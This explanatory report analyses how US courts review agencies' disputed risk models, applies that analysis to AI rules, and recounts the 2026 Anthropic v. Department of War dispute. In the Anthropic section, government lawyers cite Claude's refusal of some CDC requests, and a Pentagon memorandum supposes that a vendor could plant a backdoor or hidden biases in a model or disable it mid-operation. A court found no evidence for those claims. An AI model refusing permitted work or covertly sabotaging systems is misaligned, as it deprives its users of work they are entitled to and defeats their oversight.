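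The order also restricts worst-case reasoning. Staff must be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. The order sets no number for "highly unlikely", and forecasters differ widely on the chance that AI causes human extinction, so officials could disagree about whether the restriction covers extinction scenarios. The exception is also broad, and would clearly cover worst cases if Congress told an agency to prevent catastrophes, as the FRONTIER Act would.

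Agencies handle complaints under the order internally, and like most executive orders it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A critic can instead raise the same objection in a comment on a proposed rule. The agency must respond if the objection is significant, and a court can review the response.

### Exceptions for emergencies, foreign affairs and exports

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then often issues an interim final rule and takes comments after the rule is in effect. Courts read the exception narrowly. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the FCC claimed that a fund for captioned telephones was about to run out of money, but the D.C. Circuit found too little evidence of an emergency. A court could also find too little evidence in a forecast that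 an AI system might soon become dangerous.

Section 553 does not apply to a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. Almost any rule about trade or immigration affects other countries, so some courts, including the Ninth Circuit, accept the foreign affairs exception only if public comment would have definitely undesirable international consequences. An agency that qualifies for an exception still faces arbitrary-or-capricious review, so a court can examine its reasons even though the public had no chance to comment on them.

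The Export Control Reform Act removes that review as well. Congress exempted functions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. Commerce can therefore adopt an export control without proposing it first, publishing a model or answering comments, and a company cannot ask a judge to set the control aside as arbitrary. Commerce must still give the responsible congressional committees advance notice of new regulations and explain their intent and rationale. The Freedom of Information Act also still applies, though agencies can withhold classified documents.

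### What evidence Commerce has offered for its AI rules

Commerce has published three major AI rules or proposals through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls.

| Rule or proposal | Legal basis | Public comment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by AI developers (September 2024) | Defense Production Act | Before adoption, for 30 days | Not final when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025 |
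| AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | Export Control Reform Act | After publication | Never enforced; BIS announced its rescission in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Remote access to chips (November 2026) | Export Control Reform Act | After it took effect, until 19 January 2027 | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The 2024 proposal came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the order told Commerce to define which models and computing clusters developers must report and to keep the definition current. BIS proposed that companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations report quarterly and include the results of their safety tests. It argued mainly that defence manufacturers were starting to depend on AI models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure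 against sabotage. BIS did not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because it was asking companies for information and not restricting what they could release. The Defense Production Act has its own comment requirement and leaves judicial review in place, so a court could have examined a final rule's reasoning.

The AI Diffusion rule was far more intrusive. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of the most capable unpublished models. In the summary of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS stated that it "has determined" that the controls are necessary for national security and foreign policy. Under the ordinary rules, BIS would have had to connect that conclusion to evidence.

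The November 2026 rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips. Exporters need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior notice and comment.

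In the risk model behind the rule, Chinese companies rent the chips and use them to train or run advanced AI, which then supports military or intelligence work that harms the United States. The opening pages of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) list the harms the bureau fears, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but give no study or probability for any of them. BIS exempts data centres that rent computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because these "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption seems sensible, but it is also a risk judgement without a stated measurement.

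Public evidence for the first link is much better. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries rose quickly up the list of importers of advanced AI chips after the US tightened its controls on China. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites the White House as saying that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand (Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia were investigating whether companies had sent chips on to undeclared destinations. Fedasiuk calls Brazil the outlier among the five countries and can only suggest reasons for including it.

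BIS says in the rule's summary that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, and in the background section it calls the risk "unacceptable". Trade and enforcement records could confirm or refute the first description, but the second is a policy choice about how much smuggling the government will tolerate, which evidence could only inform.

The threshold would attract the most questions in an ordinary rulemaking. BIS set it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The bureau did not say how many chips this represents, but the National Law Review article puts it at about 758 of Nvidia's H100s. The Diffusion rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence. At full speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷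 operations a second. They would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law begins to apply, and about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

BIS could defend the threshold by pointing out that companies also use chips to run models, which takes less computing power than training the largest ones, and that a low threshold makes it harder for a Chinese developer to rent from several unconnected data centres at once. Lau and colleagues report, however, that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. A commenter could ask how the danger from 758 rented chips compares with the danger from those. The bureau would have to answer if section 553 applied, but the export-control statute allows it not to respond.

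Unusually, BIS (2026) described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. Before deferring to an agency's expertise, a judge would normally want to know that the agency had used that expertise.

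The rule's weakest point may be its legal authority. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity is not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and that Congress has not passed the bill. According to Fedasiuk, Commerce's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that the department lacked this authority. BIS also now says that a 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable."

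A company could still sue BIS for exceeding its powers, since the bar on ordinary review doesn't cover that claim, but the test is very demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce could not put it on an export blacklist over alleged human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit required a violation of a clear and specific statutory command and found none. The bureau's earlier advice shows that its lawyers once read the statute differently, but that doesn't show Congress clearly forbade the new reading.

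## How have US courts judged disputed risk models?

Judges reviewing a federal rule do not decide whether the agency's risk model is right, so they have upheld some rules based on rough predictions and rejected others based on precise-looking numbers. The outcomes have depended heavily on the wording of the statute and on how well the agency explained its choices.

### The test from *State Farm*

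The modern version of arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts from model year 1982. Its safety agency, NHTSA, thought these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year and assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and drivers could easily detach most of those belts permanently. NHTSA decided it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use and that the requirement was no longer worth its cost of about $1 billion. It repealed the requirement, and State Farm, an insurer, sued.

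The justices listed four mistakes that normally make an agency's decision arbitrary. The agency may have relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, given an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or given one too implausible to attribute to a difference of view or to expertise. The same test applies when an agency repeals a rule.

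All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. They split five to four over the belts. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, but those cars would not start until the belts were fastened, and their buyers were not typical drivers. The majority let NHTSA discount the surveys, but found that this left the agency with no direct evidence either way. It also found that NHTSA had overlooked inertia, which the agency's own studies had identified as a factor in belt use. Drivers must remember to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone unhooks it.

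Justice Byron White wrote that an agency may act under serious uncertainty but cannot justify its action merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty". It must explain the available evidence, connect it to the decision, and generally say why it is acting before looking for more. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four justices who disagreed about the seat belts, found NHTSA's explanation adequate. He also thought a change of administration was a reasonable ground for an agency to reassess a rule's costs and benefits. Pierce (2026), an administrative law scholar, describes NHTSA's second failing as a factual finding that conflicted with the record. That goes further than the opinion, in which the majority said it was not upsetting the agency's view of the facts and left NHTSA to decide how much belt use would rise.

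An agency could treat the trial of novices in a biology laboratory the way NHTSA treated its surveys, and reasonably say that novices' results are a poor predictor of what determined attackers could do. But discounting the trial would not show that AI helps attackers, and the agency would still have to base its reasoning on its other evidence.

### Models that survived

In the early 1970s, about 90% of American petrol contained lead, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Lead is poisonous at high concentrations, but people also absorbed it from food, some children ate flakes of old paint, and nobody could trace the lead in a person's blood to its source. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify the precise amount of airborne lead that endangers health. It instead considered how much cars added to people's total exposure,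 and ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years.

The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that this required proof that lead in petrol alone caused actual harm. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a divided D.C. Circuit panel sided with them, requiring the EPA to show that cars added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

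In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard a challenge to the EPA's rule on lead in petrol and upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it, so the EPA could act on a "significant risk of harm". The agency could also consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. The earlier decision had gone the other way on the same evidence, mainly because the judges read "will endanger" differently. In 1977 Congress adopted the precautionary approach by letting the EPA act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health.

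The cumulative approach would suit an agency concerned about AI-assisted cybercrime. Companies already lose money to hackers, and a victim often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Under a statute worded like the Clean Air Act, the agency could consider how much AI adds to the existing danger, without having to identify particular attacks that AI caused.

The judges in *Ethyl* also disagreed about how courts should review technical decisions. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) describes the ruling as covering "the entire gamut of judicial responses" to precautionary regulation. Chief Judge David Bazelon argued that judges without technical training should check the agency's procedure and not the science. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress expects judges to learn enough of the science to review the substance of the agency's decision. Two years later,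 in *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court weakened Bazelon's approach by ruling against courts imposing their own procedures on agencies. Judges in an AI case will therefore probably have to examine the risk model itself, though with deference to the agency.

The *Vermont Yankee* dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste buried in a salt bed would never leak after the site was sealed, though it had not yet found a suitable site. The Natural Resources Defense Council objected that this "zero release" assumption kept a real uncertainty out of every decision to license a reactor. A divided appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0.

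The Commission had disclosed that the assumption could fail if water got in after an earthquake fault opened, a meteor struck or people dug into the site. Its staff had modelled the flow of contaminated water and found the consequences insignificant. The justices also gave weight to the assumption's purpose, which was to help compare the costs and benefits of reactors, not to choose a burial site. The Commission had offset its optimism elsewhere in the same table by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. Finally, the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

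Government lawyers often quote those words, but the case is weaker support for disputed risk models than the quotation suggests. Nobody in the case seriously disputed that leak-free storage was the most probable outcome. The parties disagreed about whether licensing boards had to weigh the remaining uncertainty again for each reactor. In an AI case, the main estimate itself would be in dispute. Deference can also protect an optimistic model, so an agency that assumed a developer's safeguards would hold could also cite *Baltimore Gas*.

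In *Marsh*, a 1989 case about an Oregon dam, the Supreme Court let the Army Corps of Engineers keep its impact study unrevised despite a critical biologists' memorandum and a soil survey. The justices had little doubt that the Corps would have had to revise the study if both documents had been new and accurate. The Corps won because it had experts check them and gave written reasons for discounting them. An agency regulating AI could not expect the same result if it ignored a critical study or dismissed it without asking anyone qualified.

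### Models that failed

The Supreme Court's Benzene decision, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), is the main limit on precautionary rules. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is known to be safe, so employers had to reach the lowest feasible level. Industry objected that OSHA had no real evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. An industry witness calculated that the change would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years, while OSHA maintained that nobody could construct a reliable curve relating dose to risk.

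Five justices voted against OSHA without agreeing on a reason. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four of them that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left a significant risk and that the new one would reduce it. As examples, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

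Stevens also wrote that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the same 1 ppm limit in 1987. An AI agency would repeat OSHA's original mistake if it required the strictest feasible safeguards for any system with some dangerous capability without first estimating, at least roughly, how large the danger is.

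The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983) even though it had estimated the risk. It had banned urea-formaldehyde foam, a wall insulation that gave off formaldehyde gas. In a laboratory study, 103 of about 240 rats that breathed the gas at roughly 14 parts per million developed nasal cancer. The Commission put the study's results and measurements from people's homes into a computer model, which predicted up to 51 extra cancers per million residents.

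In Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission (1983), the Fifth Circuit threw out a ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. Most of the homes in the commission's data belonged to people who had complained, so they probably had higher formaldehyde levels than average. The judges also objected to basing the cancer estimate on a single rat experiment, writing that "[t]o make precise estimates, precise data are required." They pointed out that the predicted risk would have changed drastically if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed tumours.

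The judges were somewhat unfair in their criticism of the rat study. In a group of 240, chance alone would usually move the number of tumours by at most about 15 in either direction, so a swing of 20 would be unusual. Applying the results to people, who breathed roughly a hundredth as much gas, was more uncertain. The court also applied the stricter "substantial evidence" test, which Congress had required for this type of rule. Even so, the decision is a warning to anyone who builds an AI risk model on the novice trial, which had only a handful of successes.

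In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), manufacturers challenged the EPA's decision to list MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, as a high-risk air pollutant. The EPA had relied on a general-purpose model of how gases spread from a factory, but MDI is a solid at room temperature and barely evaporates. When the manufacturers pointed this out, the EPA kept the model without justifying its use for MDI. The D.C. Circuit held that a model does not have to fit every case perfectly, but that an agency can't use one with no rational relationship to how the substance is known to behave.

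The D.C. Circuit ruled against pessimistic assumptions in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. NMFS* (2023). North Atlantic right whales can drown or starve after getting caught in the ropes that connect lobster traps to buoys. Most entanglements go unseen, so the National Marine Fisheries Service had to estimate how many whales American lobster boats kill. When the evidence was unclear, it gave the whales the benefit of the doubt because it interpreted a 1979 congressional report as requiring this.

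The lobstermen argued that the statute contains no such instruction, and the judges agreed. The Endangered Species Act requires the Service to use the best available data to decide whether a fishery is "likely" to jeopardise a species, so the judges held that it must look for likely outcomes, not the worst ones. The Service could still make reasonable scientific assumptions to fill a gap, but it could not tilt them all in one direction as a matter of policy.

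*Ethyl* and *Maine Lobstermen* are consistent because the statutes use different words, "endanger" in *Ethyl* and "likely" in *Maine Lobstermen*. An agency could successfully defend a worst-case assumption about AI under a statute that says "endanger" but lose with the same assumption under one that says "likely."

### Who decides what "endanger" means

Judges have become less deferential to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *Loper Bright* (2024) arose when the federal government made herring fishermen pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute did not say who should pay. Lower courts had accepted the government's reading under *Chevron* (1984), which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though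 they may give weight to an agency's view, particularly if it rests on factual expertise.

The ruling left deference on facts and policy in place, because section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act calls for it. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. The judge then checks that the agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it and reasoned properly. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must first identify the grant of authority and decide for themselves how far it reaches, and only then review the agency's reasoning under *State Farm*.

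*Ethyl* would probably be decided the same way today. The judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the statute, but also said it was correct. An agency regulating AI would be more likely to lose if its reading were merely plausible. Litigants will also argue about whether some questions are legal or factual, such as whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "significant".

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows that deference on facts has limits. The EPA had adopted a plan to reduce smog-forming pollution that drifts between states. It based the requirements for 23 states on what industry could achieve at a given cost. Lower court orders then took 12 states out of the plan. Five justices put the plan on hold because the EPA had not adequately explained whether its limits still made sense for the remaining states. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting with three others, wrote that the EPA's method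 did not seem to depend on the number of states, and that nobody had clearly raised the objection during the comment period. The ruling was preliminary, but it encourages challengers to look for an input that has changed since the agency ran its model.

A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court instead sided with the agency, without dissent. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and environmental groups argued that the board's impact study should have covered the extra drilling and refining the railway might lead to. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to an agency's choices about how far to follow a chain of effects and how much detail to give, as long as those choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness.

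That helps an agency deciding where an AI risk model should stop, for instance whether to include the effects of a cyberattack on a hospital's patients. But the statute in that case, the National Environmental Policy Act, only requires agencies to study effects, so the ruling gives less protection to an agency that uses a shortened model to restrict what a company can do.

### The endangerment finding repeal

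In February 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. The EPA mostly avoided the question of how judges treat a disputed scientific model, which lawsuits over the repeal had looked likely to test. Its proposal had argued that the 2009 finding exaggerated the harms, relying heavily on a report by a Department of Energy working group. According to Mondaq's *EPA's Rescission Of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up A High‑Stakes Legal Fight*, critics attacked the report, and in January a court found that the department had broken transparency law in forming the group and drafting the report. The final rule dropped both the report and the scientific arguments. The EPA now argues mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over global climate change, which it calls the "best reading" of the Act, a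 phrase from *Loper Bright*.

The EPA still relies on one disputed model to claim that its vehicle limits were futile, because even removing all greenhouse gas emissions from new American vehicles would have a negligible effect on climate change. Opponents filed four petitions asking the agency to take public comment on this modelling, which it had not relied on before the final rule, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) adds that one of these petitions calls the futility claim incorrect and unsupported.

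On 5 October, a D.C. Circuit panel denied a group of young people's request to suspend the repeal (Lotshaw 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The court had not ruled on the merits by late November. If it decides that the EPA lacks authority, it will not need to judge the futility model.

Young people brought another case on 16 November, challenging the EPA's repeal of most of its carbon limits for power plants. *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that they rely on their constitutional rights to life and liberty, so that case may not produce a ruling on models either.

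A new administration has more trouble when it tries to abandon a rule without a new rulemaking. The EPA tightened its limit on soot from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, then stopped defending the limit in court and asked the judges to strike it down on narrow legal grounds, without disputing the science. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit anyway, according to *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*, a press release from Earthjustice, which represented some of the limit's defenders. An AI rule with a solid record might likewise survive a change of administration if someone else is willing to defend it.

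### Working rules for an agency

The decisions suggest six rules for an official who wants to rely on a disputed model:

1. Read the verb in the statute first. "Endanger" leaves room for precaution, and "likely" leaves much less.
2. Estimate the size of the risk before choosing the remedy, even if the estimate is rough.
3. Check that the model describes the thing under regulation.
4. Don't claim more precision than the data allow.
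5. State cautious assumptions openly, and show that the statute or reputable science supports them.
6. Consider the obvious alternative, and answer serious critics in writing.

An agency that follows all six can still lose if Congress never gave it the authority.

### An imagined licensing rule

Suppose Congress passed a law letting an agency license AI systems that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. The agency asks 20 specialists for the yearly chance that somebody will use a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and released without safeguards, to kill more than 50 people. Eight of them say 0.01%, eight say 0.5% and four say 5%. The agency then adopts a rule with four parts:

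- Developers must test any system above that compute threshold and report the results.
- They must get a licence before releasing it.
- When the agency reviews an application, it assumes that criminals will steal the model's weights.
- The agency refuses a licence if a panel puts the yearly chance of such an attack above 0.1%.

The agency's authority looks safe because the hypothetical law mentions licences. Without such a law, an agency might claim the power under an older statute about dangerous products or exports. Challengers would then invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists this doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference among the obstacles to updating legal definitions of frontier models.

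A court would probably uphold the general finding that these systems endanger the public. The 20 answers have a mean of 1.2%, a median of 0.5% and a geometric mean of about 0.17%. All three exceed one in a thousand, a risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might consider significant, so the agency would have to defend its choice of specialists rather than its choice of average. Without the four most worried specialists, the mean falls to 0.26% and the geometric mean to 0.07%, which is below one in a thousand. A challenger would therefore look into how the agency picked those four.

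The challenger would also ask why anyone should trust the panel. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, discusses a similar problem with machine-learning models, whose designers often can't explain a particular prediction. It concludes that an agency can probably pass arbitrary-and-capricious review by documenting how it designed, trained and tested the model. In one hypothetical, the Food and Drug Administration can't explain why a model flags certain drugs as dangerous for children, but it can show that the model's past predictions were accurate.

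A panel of specialists is similarly opaque, but the agency could document how it chose them and what it asked. It could not show that they had accurately predicted mass-casualty attacks, because there have been too few attacks to score such predictions. The agency could test its specialists on short-term questions about AI, though forecasters did badly on one such question, the result of the novice trial. The lack of a track record probably wouldn't defeat the general finding, since the law allows precaution and *Baltimore Gas* calls for courts to defer to agencies on predictions of this kind.

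The duty to test and report is the safest part of the rule because it needs the least evidence of danger, although a duty to publish could still draw a free-speech claim. The 10²⁶ threshold would probably survive as well, because courts usually accept a sensible line even if it is imperfect, but *Chemical Manufacturers* poses a risk. A developer might use 10²⁶ operations to train a weather model that can't write a sentence or plan an attack. If the agency refused to exempt that model, it would be treating it like a chatbot, much as the EPA treated a solid like a gas. A procedure for exemptions would largely solve the problem.

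Whether an agency may assume that criminals will steal the weights depends on the statute. Under "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", the agency could defend the assumption as a cautious choice if it cited real thefts or security tests. It would have a stronger case if it used the assumption for a limited purpose, such as setting security requirements. Under a law that covered only systems "likely" to cause mass casualties, a court following *Maine Lobstermen* would probably reject the assumption unless the agency showed that theft from the developer in question was likely.

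The numerical limit on licences would be the most likely to fail in court. If a developer added safeguards and a panel's risk estimates for its system fell to a quarter of the original ones, the agency would refuse the licence using the ordinary mean (0.3%) or the median (0.125%), but grant it using the geometric mean (0.04%). The result would depend on a choice of average that no data can settle, which is close to what troubled the judges in *Gulf South*. The agency would also have to explain why it didn't use an obvious alternative, such as licensing any developer that passes specified tests and security checks. Failing to discuss that option would repeat NHTSA's mistake with airbags.

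A refusal would also be an order against a single company, like the government action in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, so the agency would need evidence about that company's own system. The panel's general finding covers systems without safeguards, so it could not show that the company's safeguards are inadequate.

If a court struck down the numerical limit, the agency would want to keep the rest of the rule. After *Ohio v. EPA*, it should explain in advance why the testing duty and the compute threshold make sense without the licence test. This would be easy for testing, since the results are useful to the agency whether or not it can refuse a licence. It would be harder for the licence requirement, because the agency would have no stated ground for refusing a licence.

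## What happened when US officials acted on disputed AI risk claims in 2026?

In 2026 two US departments acted against the AI company Anthropic over risks they attributed to its models. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, designated the company a supply-chain risk. It gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, and two courts reviewed them and reached opposite results. The Commerce Department required a licence for two of Anthropic's models without stating a factual basis, and lifted the requirement before any court had reviewed it.

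### From a contract dispute to a security risk

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of War always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For some time the department raised no objection. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California recounts this history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), her 27 August order granting summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the essential facts are not in dispute.

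In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

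Anthropic thought the technology too unreliable for some lawful uses, while the department thought it dangerous to depend on a supplier that could restrict lawful uses. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

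Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute. Michael finished the memorandum on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

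Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives agencies a similar power over federal purchases. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before Judge Lin in California and the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit. The cases involved the same events and largely the same evidence.

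### The government's case

Michael's memorandum contains a risk model without numbers. He argued that an AI model is a "black box" whose workings the buyer can't inspect, so its vendor could build in hidden biases or a backdoor. He claimed that Anthropic had become hostile to the department and might therefore disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, which could lead to soldiers' deaths. He also warned of "drift", in which a model gets worse as its vendor adds new data.

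Most of the memorandum's evidence concerns Anthropic's motives. Michael wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when it claimed an approval role in operational decisions. He also cited the company's hostile statements in the press and a question from its leadership about the use of Claude during active operations. He concluded that a potentially manageable business negotiation had turned into an unacceptable threat.

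The department gave more details after Anthropic sued. Michael said that "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to the two prohibitions. The question about operations was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to one of the department's software suppliers. Government lawyers also cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

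These points have some force, since a commander can't wait for a supplier to respond, and a buyer that doubts a supplier's good faith has reason to worry about a product it can't inspect. The government maintained that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. It pointed out that Michael had kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which would make little sense if those statements were the real grievance.

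By the summer the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It now argued that the company could secretly alter a new version before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgements. The government's lawyers said that signing the contract on the department's terms would not have removed that danger.

### What the California court found missing

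Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also set the designation aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, in the part of her order that deals most directly with the quality of the risk assessment.

Lin's main objection was that the evidence did not show the kind of risk Congress had in mind. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly. The department's own 2012 instructions had referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Michael had argued that the restrictions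 met the definition because they gave the company an "operational veto". In court the government argued instead that a company that behaved this way might turn to sabotage, but Lin found that it had not explained why.

She also found nothing in the record about how Anthropic could carry out the attack. The company submitted unrebutted evidence that it can't reach a Claude model once the department has installed it, and that an installed model does not change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before use. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left distrust of the company as the only reason for treating it differently from its competitors.

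The assessment also came from the wrong official. The department's regulations require one from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while heading research and engineering and negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganisations in 2025 because it had the expertise. Lin replied that nobody had amended the regulation or shown that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. The rule also matters for the quality of the evidence, because an official in a dispute with a company is poorly placed to judge whether that company is hostile.

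Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to discuss the measures he considered in a notice to congressional committees. Hegseth wrote that none were available, but neither he nor Michael named any. The notices to the committees were identical and had no discussion of alternatives. An obvious alternative was for the department to stop buying Claude under its ordinary procurement powers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government told the court that those powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memorandum and that ordinary rules appeared to cover subcontractors too.

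The government's reasons changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to installed models was not the department's "true concern", although it had been the main danger in the memorandum.

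Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. The department had worked with Anthropic for several years without raising a supply-chain concern. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael supplied the analysis on the next working day. The documents supporting the designation all dated from 2 or 3 March or came from the litigation, except for a supplier's report from 26 February, which gave no evidence of the alleged risks. Lin contrasted this with a case in which the Supreme Court had accepted a decision officials had favoured from the start, because the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering it.

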